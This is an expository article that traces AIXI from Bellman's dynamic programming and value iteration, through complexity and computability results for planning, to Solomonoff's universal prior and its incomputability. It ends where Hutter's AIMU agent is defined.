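# AIXI: Bellman planning over Solomonoff's universal prior, and why it cannot be computed

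## Bellman's dynamic programming, for known and unknown environments (1950s and 1960s)

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximizes its expected reward in an unknown environment, which it predicts with a weighted average over all the environments a computer program could produce. Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derived it by replacing the true probabilities in the Bellman equations of dynamic programming with this average. This makes dynamic programming the natural standard for judging AIXI. A computer can run dynamic programming and stop with a known error, but no computer can run AIXI.

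The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the early 1950s for what he called multi-stage decision processes. The examples in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) include scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery and stocking department stores. In each case, someone makes repeated decisions, and each decision changes the situation for the next one.

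### The Bellman equation

A Markov decision process, the standard model of such a problem, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking a in s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare endless streams of reward, the planner multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and R, the discounted total cannot exceed R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

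Discounting is a later convention than the equation. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) has no discount factor and considers the best total over N steps. Its theorem is that this total grows in proportion to N, at the same rate for every starting state, if every state leads to every other in one step with at least some fixed positive probability. The discounted form doesn't need this condition.

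The value of a policy at a state, Vπ(s), is the expected discounted reward from s onward when the planner follows π. That total splits into the reward of the first step and everything after it. Everything after it is again a discounted total, which starts from the next state and counts for γ times as much because it begins one step later. So

Vπ(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. To get from a given policy to the best one, Bellman used what he named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the decisions that follow it must themselves form an optimal policy for the state to which it led. The Markov property makes this legitimate, since nothing before s′ has any bearing on what can happen after it. Write V∗(s) for the optimal value, the best that any policy can reach from s. If the planner takes action a now and acts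 optimally afterwards, it can expect r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′). The best first action is the one for which this quantity is largest, and therefore

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation. There is one for each state, with V∗ on both sides. Once a planner has solved them all, it only has to take, in each state, the action that makes the bracket largest.

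The older approach Bellman described was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and pick the best. Two choices at each of fifty stages already give about 10¹⁵ sequences. The list is even longer when chance intervenes, because a sensible plan must include a decision for each outcome. Bellman objected that this approach demands too much information, since a person who knows what to do in the present state doesn't yet need to know what he will do later.

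One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a delicate digging machine. In each mine the machine either brings up a fixed fraction of the remaining gold or breaks for good, with probabilities that differ between the mines. The state is the pair of amounts remaining, and the functional equation has a simple solution, which is to dig in the mine where the expected gold from the next attempt, divided by the chance of losing the machine, is greater. But Bellman added that Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample to this rule in more complicated processes. Most problems have no simple solution, so the planner has to compute one.

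### Value iteration, by hand

The usual way to compute is value iteration. Start with any table of guesses V₀, one number per state, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and take what comes out as the next table:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ].

One pass over all the states is a sweep. Bellman knew the procedure as the method of successive approximations.

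Take two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A the planner may stay, which pays 1, or move to B, which pays 0. In B every step pays 2 and the planner remains there. The value of B is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. In A, staying for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving at once is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying for one step and acting optimally afterwards gives 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18, so V∗(A) = 18. Starting from zero, value iteration gives these tables:

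| Sweep k | A, if it stays first | A, if it moves first | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | 20 × 0.9ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 6.88 | 13.12 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 11.03 | 11.03 | 13.03 | 6.97 |
| 51 | 17.11 | 17.91 | 17.91 | 19.91 | 0.09 |

Because the first guesses were zero, the table after k sweeps holds the best a planner could do if the process ended after k steps. Staying in A is better with two steps left, but moving is better with three or more. A planner that always looked exactly two steps ahead would therefore stay in A forever and collect 10, when it could have collected 18.

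The last column is a bound on the error. Let d be the largest difference, over all states, between the current table and the optimal values. For any state and action, the immediate reward does not depend on the table. The expected later value is an average of table entries, each wrong by at most d, so the average is wrong by at most d, and the discount factor reduces this to at most γd. Every action's computed score is therefore within γd of its true score. The highest computed score is also within γd of the highest true score, because the best action scores at most γd below its true score and no action scores more than γd above its own. The new table is therefore wrong by at most γd, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

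In the example, no value can exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the first table is wrong by at most 20. After k sweeps the error is at most 20 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.103 after 50 sweeps and 0.093 after 51, so 51 sweeps guarantee an error below 0.1. The planner can work this out before it begins, since it needs only the largest reward and the discount factor. The effective horizon for an error of 0.1 is also 51 steps, after which discounting has made all the remaining reward worth less than 0.1. The horizon grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same two states would need 757 sweeps.

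A bound on the error in the values can also show which action is better. After 37 sweeps, the score of each action in A is within 0.37 of its true value. The two scores differ by 0.8, which is more than their combined error of 0.74, so moving is certainly better. Moving had scored higher since the third sweep, but the error bound was too wide to prove it better until the 37th. If the two actions had exactly the same value, their margins of error would overlap however many sweeps were run. This does no harm in a small table, because either action would do and linear programming can solve the equations exactly.

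Value iteration is the model for what the following sections call a controlled approximation, which is a procedure with a computable bound on its error wherever one stops it. Bellman had already observed in 1954 that successive approximation converges geometrically under conditions that usually follow from the physical background of a problem. He also recommended improving the policy directly instead of the table of values, because each new policy is then at least as good as the last.

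### Computable and affordable

Explaining what AIXI loses requires a definition of what a computer can do, and the usual one is Alan Turing's from 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given internal state and symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some rules make the machine halt. Turing machines can carry out any program in any modern programming language, given enough time. A universal Turing machine reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it, as an ordinary computer runs whatever program is loaded.

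A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right answer on every input. If the answer is a real number with endless decimals, the machine also receives a tolerance ε and must halt with a number within ε of the true value. The optimal values of a finite Markov decision process are computable in this sense, and the 51 sweeps are one such computation, with ε = 0.1.

Some well-defined functions are not computable. The halting problem is to decide, for a given program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Suppose that a program H solved this problem for every program and input. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if the program halts, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction,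 so H cannot exist.

There is nevertheless a procedure that approaches the answer. It runs the program and reports "does not halt" until the program stops, then switches to "halts". For every program this report is correct from some moment on, but an observer who still reads "does not halt" cannot know whether to believe it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any procedure of this sort gives an answer close to the correct one if it runs long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough. Value iteration is clearly different, because its remaining error can be bounded at every step.

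A computable problem may still be far too large to solve in practice. In 1954 Bellman complained of a "price of excessive dimensionality", which "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe". He meant the work of listing whole sequences of decisions. Dynamic programming avoids that work, but its table of states can still be too large, a problem Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. In his 1957 example, a machine has several sources of failure, and for each of them the owner records how many items the machine has produced since the last inspection. The owner must decide whether to go on producing, inspect or replace a part. The state is the whole list of counters. If each counter can take 100 values, three sources of failure give a million states, which a computer can handle easily, but ten give 10²⁰. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need about three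 thousand years for a single sweep.

None of this changes the error bound, because each sweep shrinks the error by the same factor however many states there are. With unlimited time, a person could reach any accuracy he liked. Unlimited computation would likewise solve chess by exhaustive search. Hutter contrasts chess with driving a car or surviving in nature, which unlimited computation would not make trivial, because the difficulty is in saying what the problem is.

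### Unknown environments

So far the planner has known every transition probability. Bellman knew early on that this was the exception, and at the end of his 1954 survey he pointed to work on "learning processes" as a source of very difficult mathematics. In 1959, Bellman and Kalaba treated the case of unknown probabilities systematically in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*. They listed Abraham Wald's sequential analysis and Herbert Robbins's work on the sequential design of experiments among the predecessors.

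They arranged decision problems in levels. At level zero, each decision has one certain result. At level one, the result is random, with known probabilities. At level two, the probabilities are fixed, but the planner does not know them. They remarked that probability theory had put the mathematician in "the ironical position of making precise what we mean by ignorance", and they took this further at level two. There the planner needs a prior, an initial estimate of the unknown distribution, which it treats as the true one until it learns more. It also needs a rule for revising the estimate after each observation.

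Given these, the old method applies. The planner's state is now a pair: the physical state p, and what Bellman and Kalaba call the information pattern G, the current estimate of how decisions turn out. A decision q leads to an observed new state w, and the observation changes G into a revised estimate H. The best expected result with N steps to go is then

f_N(p; G) = max over q of the average, under G, of f_{N−1}(w; H).

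This is the recurrence for known environments, with the planner's beliefs added to the state. The planner may not know the actual environment, but it knows exactly how each possible observation would change its beliefs, which is enough to apply the recurrence. Control engineers and statisticians came to call this approach Bayesian adaptive control.

Bellman and Kalaba worked through an example in which a quantity u changes at each step to au + r + v, where v is the planner's correction, within fixed limits, and r is a random disturbance equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. The aim is to keep u small. If p is known, the state is just the current value of u. If p is unknown, the planner starts with a prior over p and updates it by Bayes' rule. After m ones and n zeros, each value of p has a weight proportional to pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ times its prior weight. The counts m and n therefore contain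 all the information that past disturbances give about p, and the state becomes three numbers, u, m and n. Without this reduction, the recurrence runs over functions whose arguments are themselves functions, which Bellman and Kalaba acknowledged "effectively prevents" computation.

An even smaller example shows how the recurrence handles an unknown probability. A planner has two pulls and can choose either of two levers each time. One lever always pays 0.52. The other pays 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, and the prior gives equal weight to all values of p between 0 and 1. After m successes and n failures, the expected chance of success is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), which starts at 1/2. The sure lever is therefore better for a single pull, but with two pulls the planner should try the uncertain lever first. That pull has an expected payoff of 0.5. If it succeeds, which has probability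 1/2, the expected chance of success rises to 2/3 and the planner pulls the same lever again. If it fails, the chance falls to 1/3 and the planner switches to the sure lever. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.52 = 1.093, against 1.04 for pulling the sure lever twice. The recurrence needs no separate bonus for exploration because it updates the planner's beliefs after each outcome and so already counts the value of learning. The planner explores exactly as much as the prior makes worthwhile.

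There is a second way to write the same thing. The belief at any moment depends only on the prior and on what has happened, so the planner can take the whole history of its actions and percepts as its state, where a percept is whatever the environment returns after an action, reward included. Let ρ(e | h, a) be the probability of percept e after history h and action a, averaged over everything the planner thinks possible. Then

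V∗(h) = maxₐ Σ ρ(e | h, a) [ reward in e + γ V∗(h, a, e) ],

with the sum over percepts e. Planning now means alternately maximising over actions and averaging over percepts down to some depth, which is called expectimax. No Markov assumption remains, because a complete history leaves nothing out. The price is that no history ever occurs twice. In the two-state example the planner reused two table entries in every sweep; here each history needs an entry of its own. With only two actions and two percepts there are 4⁵¹ histories of 51 steps, or about 5 × 10³⁰.

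A planner can also use histories and beliefs when it knows all the probabilities but cannot see the state, as when a doctor observes symptoms but not the disease. Karl Johan Åström set out the general theory for finitely many states in 1965, and the model is now called a partially observable Markov decision process. The belief here is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to the chance of seeing o in s′ times Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where b is the old belief. An unknown constant such as Bellman and Kalaba's p fits the same model as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

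The proof of the error bound applies unchanged to beliefs and histories, because it uses only an average, a maximum and the discount factor. Planning in an unknown environment can therefore still be approximated with a bounded error, however much computation that takes, as long as a program can compute the prior and carry out the revisions. Bellman's stated aim in *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961) was to make deterministic, stochastic and adaptive problems amenable to solution by machine. He and Kalaba said little about how to choose the prior. They assumed that the planner has one and noted that a beta distribution is convenient for p.

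### How hard planning is when the model is known

From the 1980s on, computer scientists worked out exactly how hard these problems are to solve. Their results are easy to misquote, because a small change in how a problem is defined can greatly change its difficulty.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied the case in which the planner sees the state and has the full table of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. They asked whether, given this table and a number, some policy has an expected value that reaches the number. Computers were already known to be able to answer this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, for a finite horizon, an infinite discounted horizon, and the average reward per step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that all three versions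 are P-complete, which makes them as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Unless most specialists are wrong about the class P, running many processors in parallel cannot speed up such planning dramatically. The deterministic versions, in which each action has a certain result, can be solved very fast in parallel.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the table. The curse of dimensionality makes the table itself long, so the result does not help with a machine that has ten sources of failure. The way the horizon is written also matters. A horizon of one million takes only twenty binary digits to write, but value iteration needs a million sweeps for it. Pérez and Shirmohammadi, with co-authors, showed that computing an optimal policy for a horizon given in binary is EXPTIME-complete, which settled a question open since the 1987 article. In the worst case, any method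 therefore needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

When the state is hidden, the question is whether some policy, which may use everything observed so far, has an expected total above a given threshold over a given number of steps, where the number of steps is no larger than the description of the problem. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Polynomial memory is enough because expectimax can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and discard each branch when it is done, though the number of branches is exponential. The 1987 article already contained this result, as *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* acknowledges, but the literature often credits it to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, by Mundhenk,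 Goldsmith, Lusena and colleagues (2000). Mundhenk and colleagues studied how the answer changes with what the planner can observe, how compact the description is and what type of policy is allowed. For example, if only policies with a short description are allowed, the problem drops to the class NP^PP, which lies within PSPACE.

When states are hidden and the number of steps has no fixed limit (an infinite or indefinite horizon), no program can correctly decide in every case whether some policy has an expected value above a given threshold. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 and gave the full account in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of letters and jump at random between finitely many states with probabilities that depend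 on the letter. It was already known to be undecidable whether any string leads such an automaton to an accepting state with more than a given probability. If the letters are treated as actions and the planner observes nothing useful, a plan is a string, so the planning question is undecidable too.

Their theorem covers both discounted and undiscounted rewards. It is consistent with the error bound, which also holds for hidden states, because with discounting only the comparison with an exact number is undecidable. A program can search to the effective horizon and find the optimal value to within any ε. If the true value lies above or below the threshold, a small enough ε will eventually show this. If the two are equal, the program can go on refining forever without establishing that they are, and no other program can settle the comparison in every case. A planner that only has to be within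 ε of the best never needs to make this comparison. Without discounting, there is no effective horizon at which to cut off the search, and even approximating the optimal value is undecidable in general.

Leike and Hutter later extended the positive part of this result to any environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including those with hidden states and those that are not Markov. If rewards are discounted, a program can compute an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the optimal value after every history.

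## Solomonoff's universal prior over programs (1960s and 1970s)

Bellman and Kalaba's planner needs a prior over environments, which they left the user to choose. In the same years, Ray Solomonoff was looking for a prior that would work for every problem. He had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he attended lectures by Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to determine by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's.

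His problem is prediction, with no actions or rewards. A predictor receives a sequence of symbols, here always 0s and 1s, and gives a probability for the next one. A statistician would usually choose a class of models, such as coins with an unknown bias, and put a prior on that class. If the sequence is the binary digits of π, no coin in the class will predict it, however much data arrives. Solomonoff wanted one predictor that would learn any pattern a computer can produce.

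In 1956, at the Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence, Solomonoff discussed the problem with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding the input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence was not a problem of that form. McCarthy wondered whether it might be, because if a machine printed the known beginning and kept printing, the rest might be a reasonable extrapolation. But many programs print the same beginning and then diverge. Solomonoff eventually decided to keep all of them and give the shorter ones more weight, an approach he first set out in a 1960 report. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four versions of the idea and, by his own account, "few rigorous results".

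### From program lengths to probabilities

The definition in use today comes from Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who put the idea on a firm footing around 1970. It needs a universal Turing machine U of a special kind, called monotone. U reads its program bit by bit from one tape and prints symbols on another, where it cannot erase them. For a finite string x,

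M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. A program here contains only the bits that U has read by the time it finishes printing x. M(x) is also the probability that the output begins with x if someone fills the program tape by tossing a fair coin, since a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). To predict, one divides. After x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

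Levin's monotone machine fixed a problem in Solomonoff's 1960 report. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so weights of 2^(−n) add up to one for each length and to infinity over all lengths. To keep the total finite, Solomonoff had added a factor that shrank the weights of longer strings. A monotone machine doesn't need this factor, because no program in the sum is the beginning of another, so the total cannot exceed one.

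The length of the shortest program for a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. A string of a million 0s has a very short program. Most strings have no short program, because there are fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Kolmogorov arrived at this measure independently a few years after Solomonoff, for whom it was a by-product. M counts all the programs for a string, but the shortest has the most weight. Gács and Vitányi bound the difference between −log₂ M(x) and the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. −log₂ M(x) is never larger than that length, and is smaller by at most twice the logarithm of the length, which is about 20 bits for a program of 1,000 bits.

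The sum also covers sources that involve chance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) explains that a program can begin with instructions for a random process and then use the rest of its tape as the random bits. If c bits tell U to copy whatever follows, every string of n symbols receives at least 2^(−c) × 2^(−n), which is a fixed weight times the string's probability under fair coin flips. M therefore amounts to a weighted average of the predictions of all possible machines, and AIXI uses it in this form.

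Some programs print x and then run forever but print nothing more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). An assignment with this defect is called a semimeasure. Solomonoff never liked the defect, and he argued for years with Levin and Robert Solovay in favour of rescaling M into a proper probability. Levin accepted it because it came with a useful property, lower semicomputability. This means that a program can produce an endless series of estimates of M(x) that never fall and that approach the true value, though nobody can tell how far any estimate is from that value.

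### A machine with three programs

Suppose a machine has only three working programs. A 2-bit program prints 0000…, a 3-bit program prints 0101…, and a 5-bit program prints 0111…. All other inputs print nothing. The programs' weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, or 8/32, 4/32 and 1/32. Then M(0) = 13/32 and M(1) = 0, and the remaining 19/32 is the weight of the inputs that print nothing.

After a first 0, all three programs are still possible, but only the first outputs another 0, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/13. If the next symbol is 1, the first program is ruled out and the alternating program holds 4/5 of the remaining weight. A second machine could run the same three programs with the lengths of the first and third swapped.

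| Symbols seen | Probability that 0 comes next, first machine | Probability that 0 comes next, second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/13 | 1/13 |
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 4/5 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |

After one symbol, the two machines assign probabilities of 8/13 and 1/13 to the same event. The second machine initially gives the most weight to the program for 0111…, but if the sequence begins 00, the first two symbols rule that program out, and the machines agree from then on. This correction works because the next symbol arrives regardless of the prediction, which may not hold for an agent whose actions determine what it observes.

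### Dominance, the error bound and invariance

A universal machine has infinitely many programs for every finite string, so its predictions do not jump to certainty as they do here. What it has is a guarantee against every rival. Take any monotone machine T, and let r be the string of bits that makes U imitate T. Each program p of T becomes the program rp on U, with a weight 2^(−|r|) times as large. Write M_T for the semimeasure that T produces from coin tosses. Then, for every x,

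M(x) ≥ 2^(−|r|) M_T(x).

This property is called dominance. Levin showed that such machines produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure, up to a constant factor. M therefore dominates all of these semimeasures, which include every computable probability assignment. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter call dominance the key to the convergence results.

The bound is easiest to understand in terms of logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. The losses over a whole string add up to −log₂ of the string's probability. M's total loss on any sequence, however long, therefore exceeds T's by at most |r| bits. On the first toy machine, M gives the successive symbols of 0101… the probabilities 13/32, 5/13, 4/5, and then 1 forever. Their product is 1/8, so the total loss is exactly 3 bits, the length of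 the alternating program.

Troiani and Murfet recently applied dominance to statistical models with continuous parameters that meet some smoothness conditions. For each model, they build a single machine whose semimeasure stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that the whole model gives to the data. M can therefore fall short of any such model by at most a constant factor, even though M is defined using only discrete programs.

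Solomonoff proved the error bound in 1978. Suppose the symbols come from a source μ whose probabilities some program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. The squared error at each step is the sum, over the possible next symbols, of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones. The expected total of these errors over the entire infinite sequence is finite, at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. The proof uses only dominance, which implies that M's total log loss is at most about K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knows μ. The expected excess is a sum with one term for each step, and each term, converted from bits to natural logarithms, is at least as large as that step's squared error.

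A source that takes 100 bits to describe can therefore cause a total squared error of at most about 69, and no more than 693 steps can have an expected squared error of 0.1 or above. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the digits of π in even positions and random digits in odd ones. M's predictions approach certainty on the digits of π and 1/2 on the random digits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also quotes Hutter's bound on the number of mistakes. If a predictor that knows μ would make E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a number of order √E.

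Unlike the guarantee for value iteration, this one limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur, so a long run of good predictions does not rule out a bad one at the next step. The limit also depends on K(μ), which is unknown because μ is unknown. A user of Bellman's planner can bound its error after 51 sweeps, but a user of M could not do the same even after 51 million symbols.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of U matters. If V is another universal machine, some program of c bits makes V imitate U, so the complexity of any string or source is at most c bits greater on V than on U. The constant c does not depend on the string or source, and switching from U to V raises the bound on the total error by at most c × ln 2. For the 100-bit source, an interpreter of 1,000 bits would raise the bound from 69 to about 760, which is still finite.

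The theorem constrains individual predictions less tightly. M_U and M_V stay within constant factors of each other on whole strings, but a prediction is a ratio of two such values, so their predictions can differ widely, as 8/13 and 1/13 do. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that assign it complexities differing by any amount. For any two versions of the prior, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This does not contradict the 1978 theorem, because a computable source produces such sequences with probability zero.

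### Why no program can compute M

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol at each step and outputting a symbol to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step.

Laplace's rule, which estimated the chance of success on the uncertain lever in the previous section, gives the next 1 a probability of (m + 1)/(m + n + 2) after m ones and n zeros. The rule fails on a sequence that starts with 0 and always continues with the less likely symbol, or with 0 if the two are equally likely. After 0, the rule gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 1. After 01, the two symbols are equally likely, so the next is 0. After 010, the probability of 0 is 3/5, so the next is 1. The result is 0101…, which is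 about the simplest pattern after a constant one, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

Leike and Hutter apply the same construction to M. If M were computable, one could compute a sequence z in which each symbol has probability at most 1/2 under M, given the symbols before it. M would then give the first t symbols of z a probability of at most 2^(−t). But because z is computable, dominance requires M to give every beginning of z at least some fixed positive probability. If that minimum is 2^(−500), the first 501 symbols must have a probability of at least 2^(−500) and at most 2^(−501), which is impossible. Hence M is not computable.

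The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it against Carnap in 1963. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can do both. One of Solomonoff's 1964 models was a weighted average of all computable probability assignments, and he noted that it was not computable.

No program can list exactly the computable probability assignments, because some programs stop printing and no general test can identify them. Levin solved this by including these programs. A program can easily list all monotone machines, and their average is M. M is a semimeasure because some of the machines stop, but it now belongs to the class it averages over.

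An algorithm can also approach M(x) from below by running all programs in turns, a few more steps each time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The amount still missing from the total depends on whether the programs still running will ever print x, which is the halting problem again.

Predictions are harder to approach, because both the numerator and the denominator of M(x0)/M(x) change. Suppose that on the first toy machine the alternating program finishes first, then the program for 0000…, then the one for 0111…. The estimated probability of a 0 after a 0 starts at 0, rises to 8/12, then falls to 8/13. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no cleverer method could approach M's predictions from below. Suppose some program could. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program shows that M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, writing a 0 instead,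 and repeating the process. The program would always show this eventually, since M would learn an endless run of 1s. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 at every 0. This happens infinitely often, which contradicts the error bound. The predictions of M are therefore only limit computable, meaning that estimates converge to them but may rise or fall along the way.

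### Whether any prior is universal

Most Bayesians and machine learning theorists hold that no prior or learning method suits every problem, because the assumptions that help it on some data fail on other data. Solomonoff's advocates think M is an exception. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi writes that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior "with almost the same resulting predictions", and that this partly resolves the old problem of where a valid prior should come from.

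Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal". One is that M learns every computable source. This is a theorem, but it covers every source in the world only if the world is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". An average of all computable probability assignments also learns the same sources, and it is a full probability measure, while M is only a semimeasure. Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to this average if the predictor need not be computable.

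"Universal" could also mean that no rival predictor ever beats M by more than a constant, whatever source produces the data. The natural rivals are the computable predictors, but M is not computable. Widening the class to all lower semicomputable predictors does not help, because M's predictions are not lower semicomputable either. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Gács and Vitányi call the criticism justified, but answer that one cannot expect the source and the predictor to obey the same restriction. The two sides agree on the mathematics and differ over whether a rule that cannot be computed counts as a method. Sterkenburg is right by Bellman's standard, which requires a solution that a machine can carry out.

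Sunehag and Hutter offer a separate defence of the choice of machine. They derive the prior from four principles. One is indifference, under which the preference between programs before any data may depend only on their length. They show that the result of indifference depends on the description, using a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. The carrot has probability 1/2 if the code first separates fruit from vegetables, and 1/3 if each object has its own letter. They therefore allow only universal codes, which can differ from one another by no more than a constant factor. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* adds that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable universal machines. That seems fair for two ordinary programming languages, but it leaves "reasonable" undefined for machines in general.

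Several papers from 2026 try to do better. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* suggests that everyone settle on one reference machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it, and write programs in whatever language they like on top of it. This would give people a common prior, but no reason to think it is a good one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* puts a further prior over the universal machines themselves and proves that this yields the same class of priors as before, so averaging over machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. *Realism about the external world* keeps only the predictions that hold for every universal machine, for instance that another 1 becomes almost certain after enough 1s, though how many are enough still depends on the machine.

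Many advocates also think M justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg doubts this because the same class of priors results when the random input comes from certain distributions other than a fair coin, and under those a shorter program need not have more weight. The guarantee of good predictions comes from dominance, which all these priors share however they are written.

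Solomonoff did not regard incomputability as an obstacle. In a 2009 abstract, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that it "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", since one can approximate M and treat the ideal as a gold standard. But anyone who approximates M must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which predicts badly on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method one can find a universal machine and a limit on computation for which the method counts as an approximation of M, so the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method until someone has chosen the machine.

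Sterkenburg reports a dilemma that critics have drawn from this. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of machine by noting that all versions of M converge when the data come from a computable source, and they answer the objection about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But the approximations need not converge with one another. For example, Laplace's rule never learns the sequence 0101…. A predictor that starts with equal weights on Laplace's rule and the alternating program gives the alternating program 97 percent of the weight after four symbols. Both predictors are computable, but their predictions for this sequence never converge.

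## Hutter's AIXI: Bellman planning over the universal prior (2000 to 2005)

Solomonoff's theory covers only prediction. A predictor's forecasts don't affect the next symbol, so there is nothing to plan. In April 2000 Marcus Hutter published a first paper on an agent that uses the same prior to choose actions, and he developed the theory further until his 2005 book. His agent is Bellman and Kalaba's planner with a prior that covers every computable environment.

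### AIMU, the agent that knows its environment

Hutter began with an agent that knows the true environment μ, which he named AIμ, or AIMU. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation o and a reward r. Hutter pictured the agent and environment as Turing machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine can read the other's output but not its working memory. A percept may depend on the entire history so far, but an action cannot change earlier percepts.

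He assumed finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between zero and some maximum, and a lifetime of m cycles. With a finite lifetime the total reward is finite, so the agent needs no discount factor. Let μ(e | h, a) be the probability of percept e after history h and action a. The optimal value is then

V∗(h) = maxₐ Σ μ(e | h, a) [ r + V∗(hae) ],

where the sum runs over all percepts e, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history h extended by a and e. The value is zero once the history contains m cycles. This is the Bellman equation for histories from the first section, with a lifetime in place of discounting.

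Anyone who substitutes the equation into itself until cycle m gets the unrolled form. In cycle k, after history h, AIMU takes the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] μ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ).

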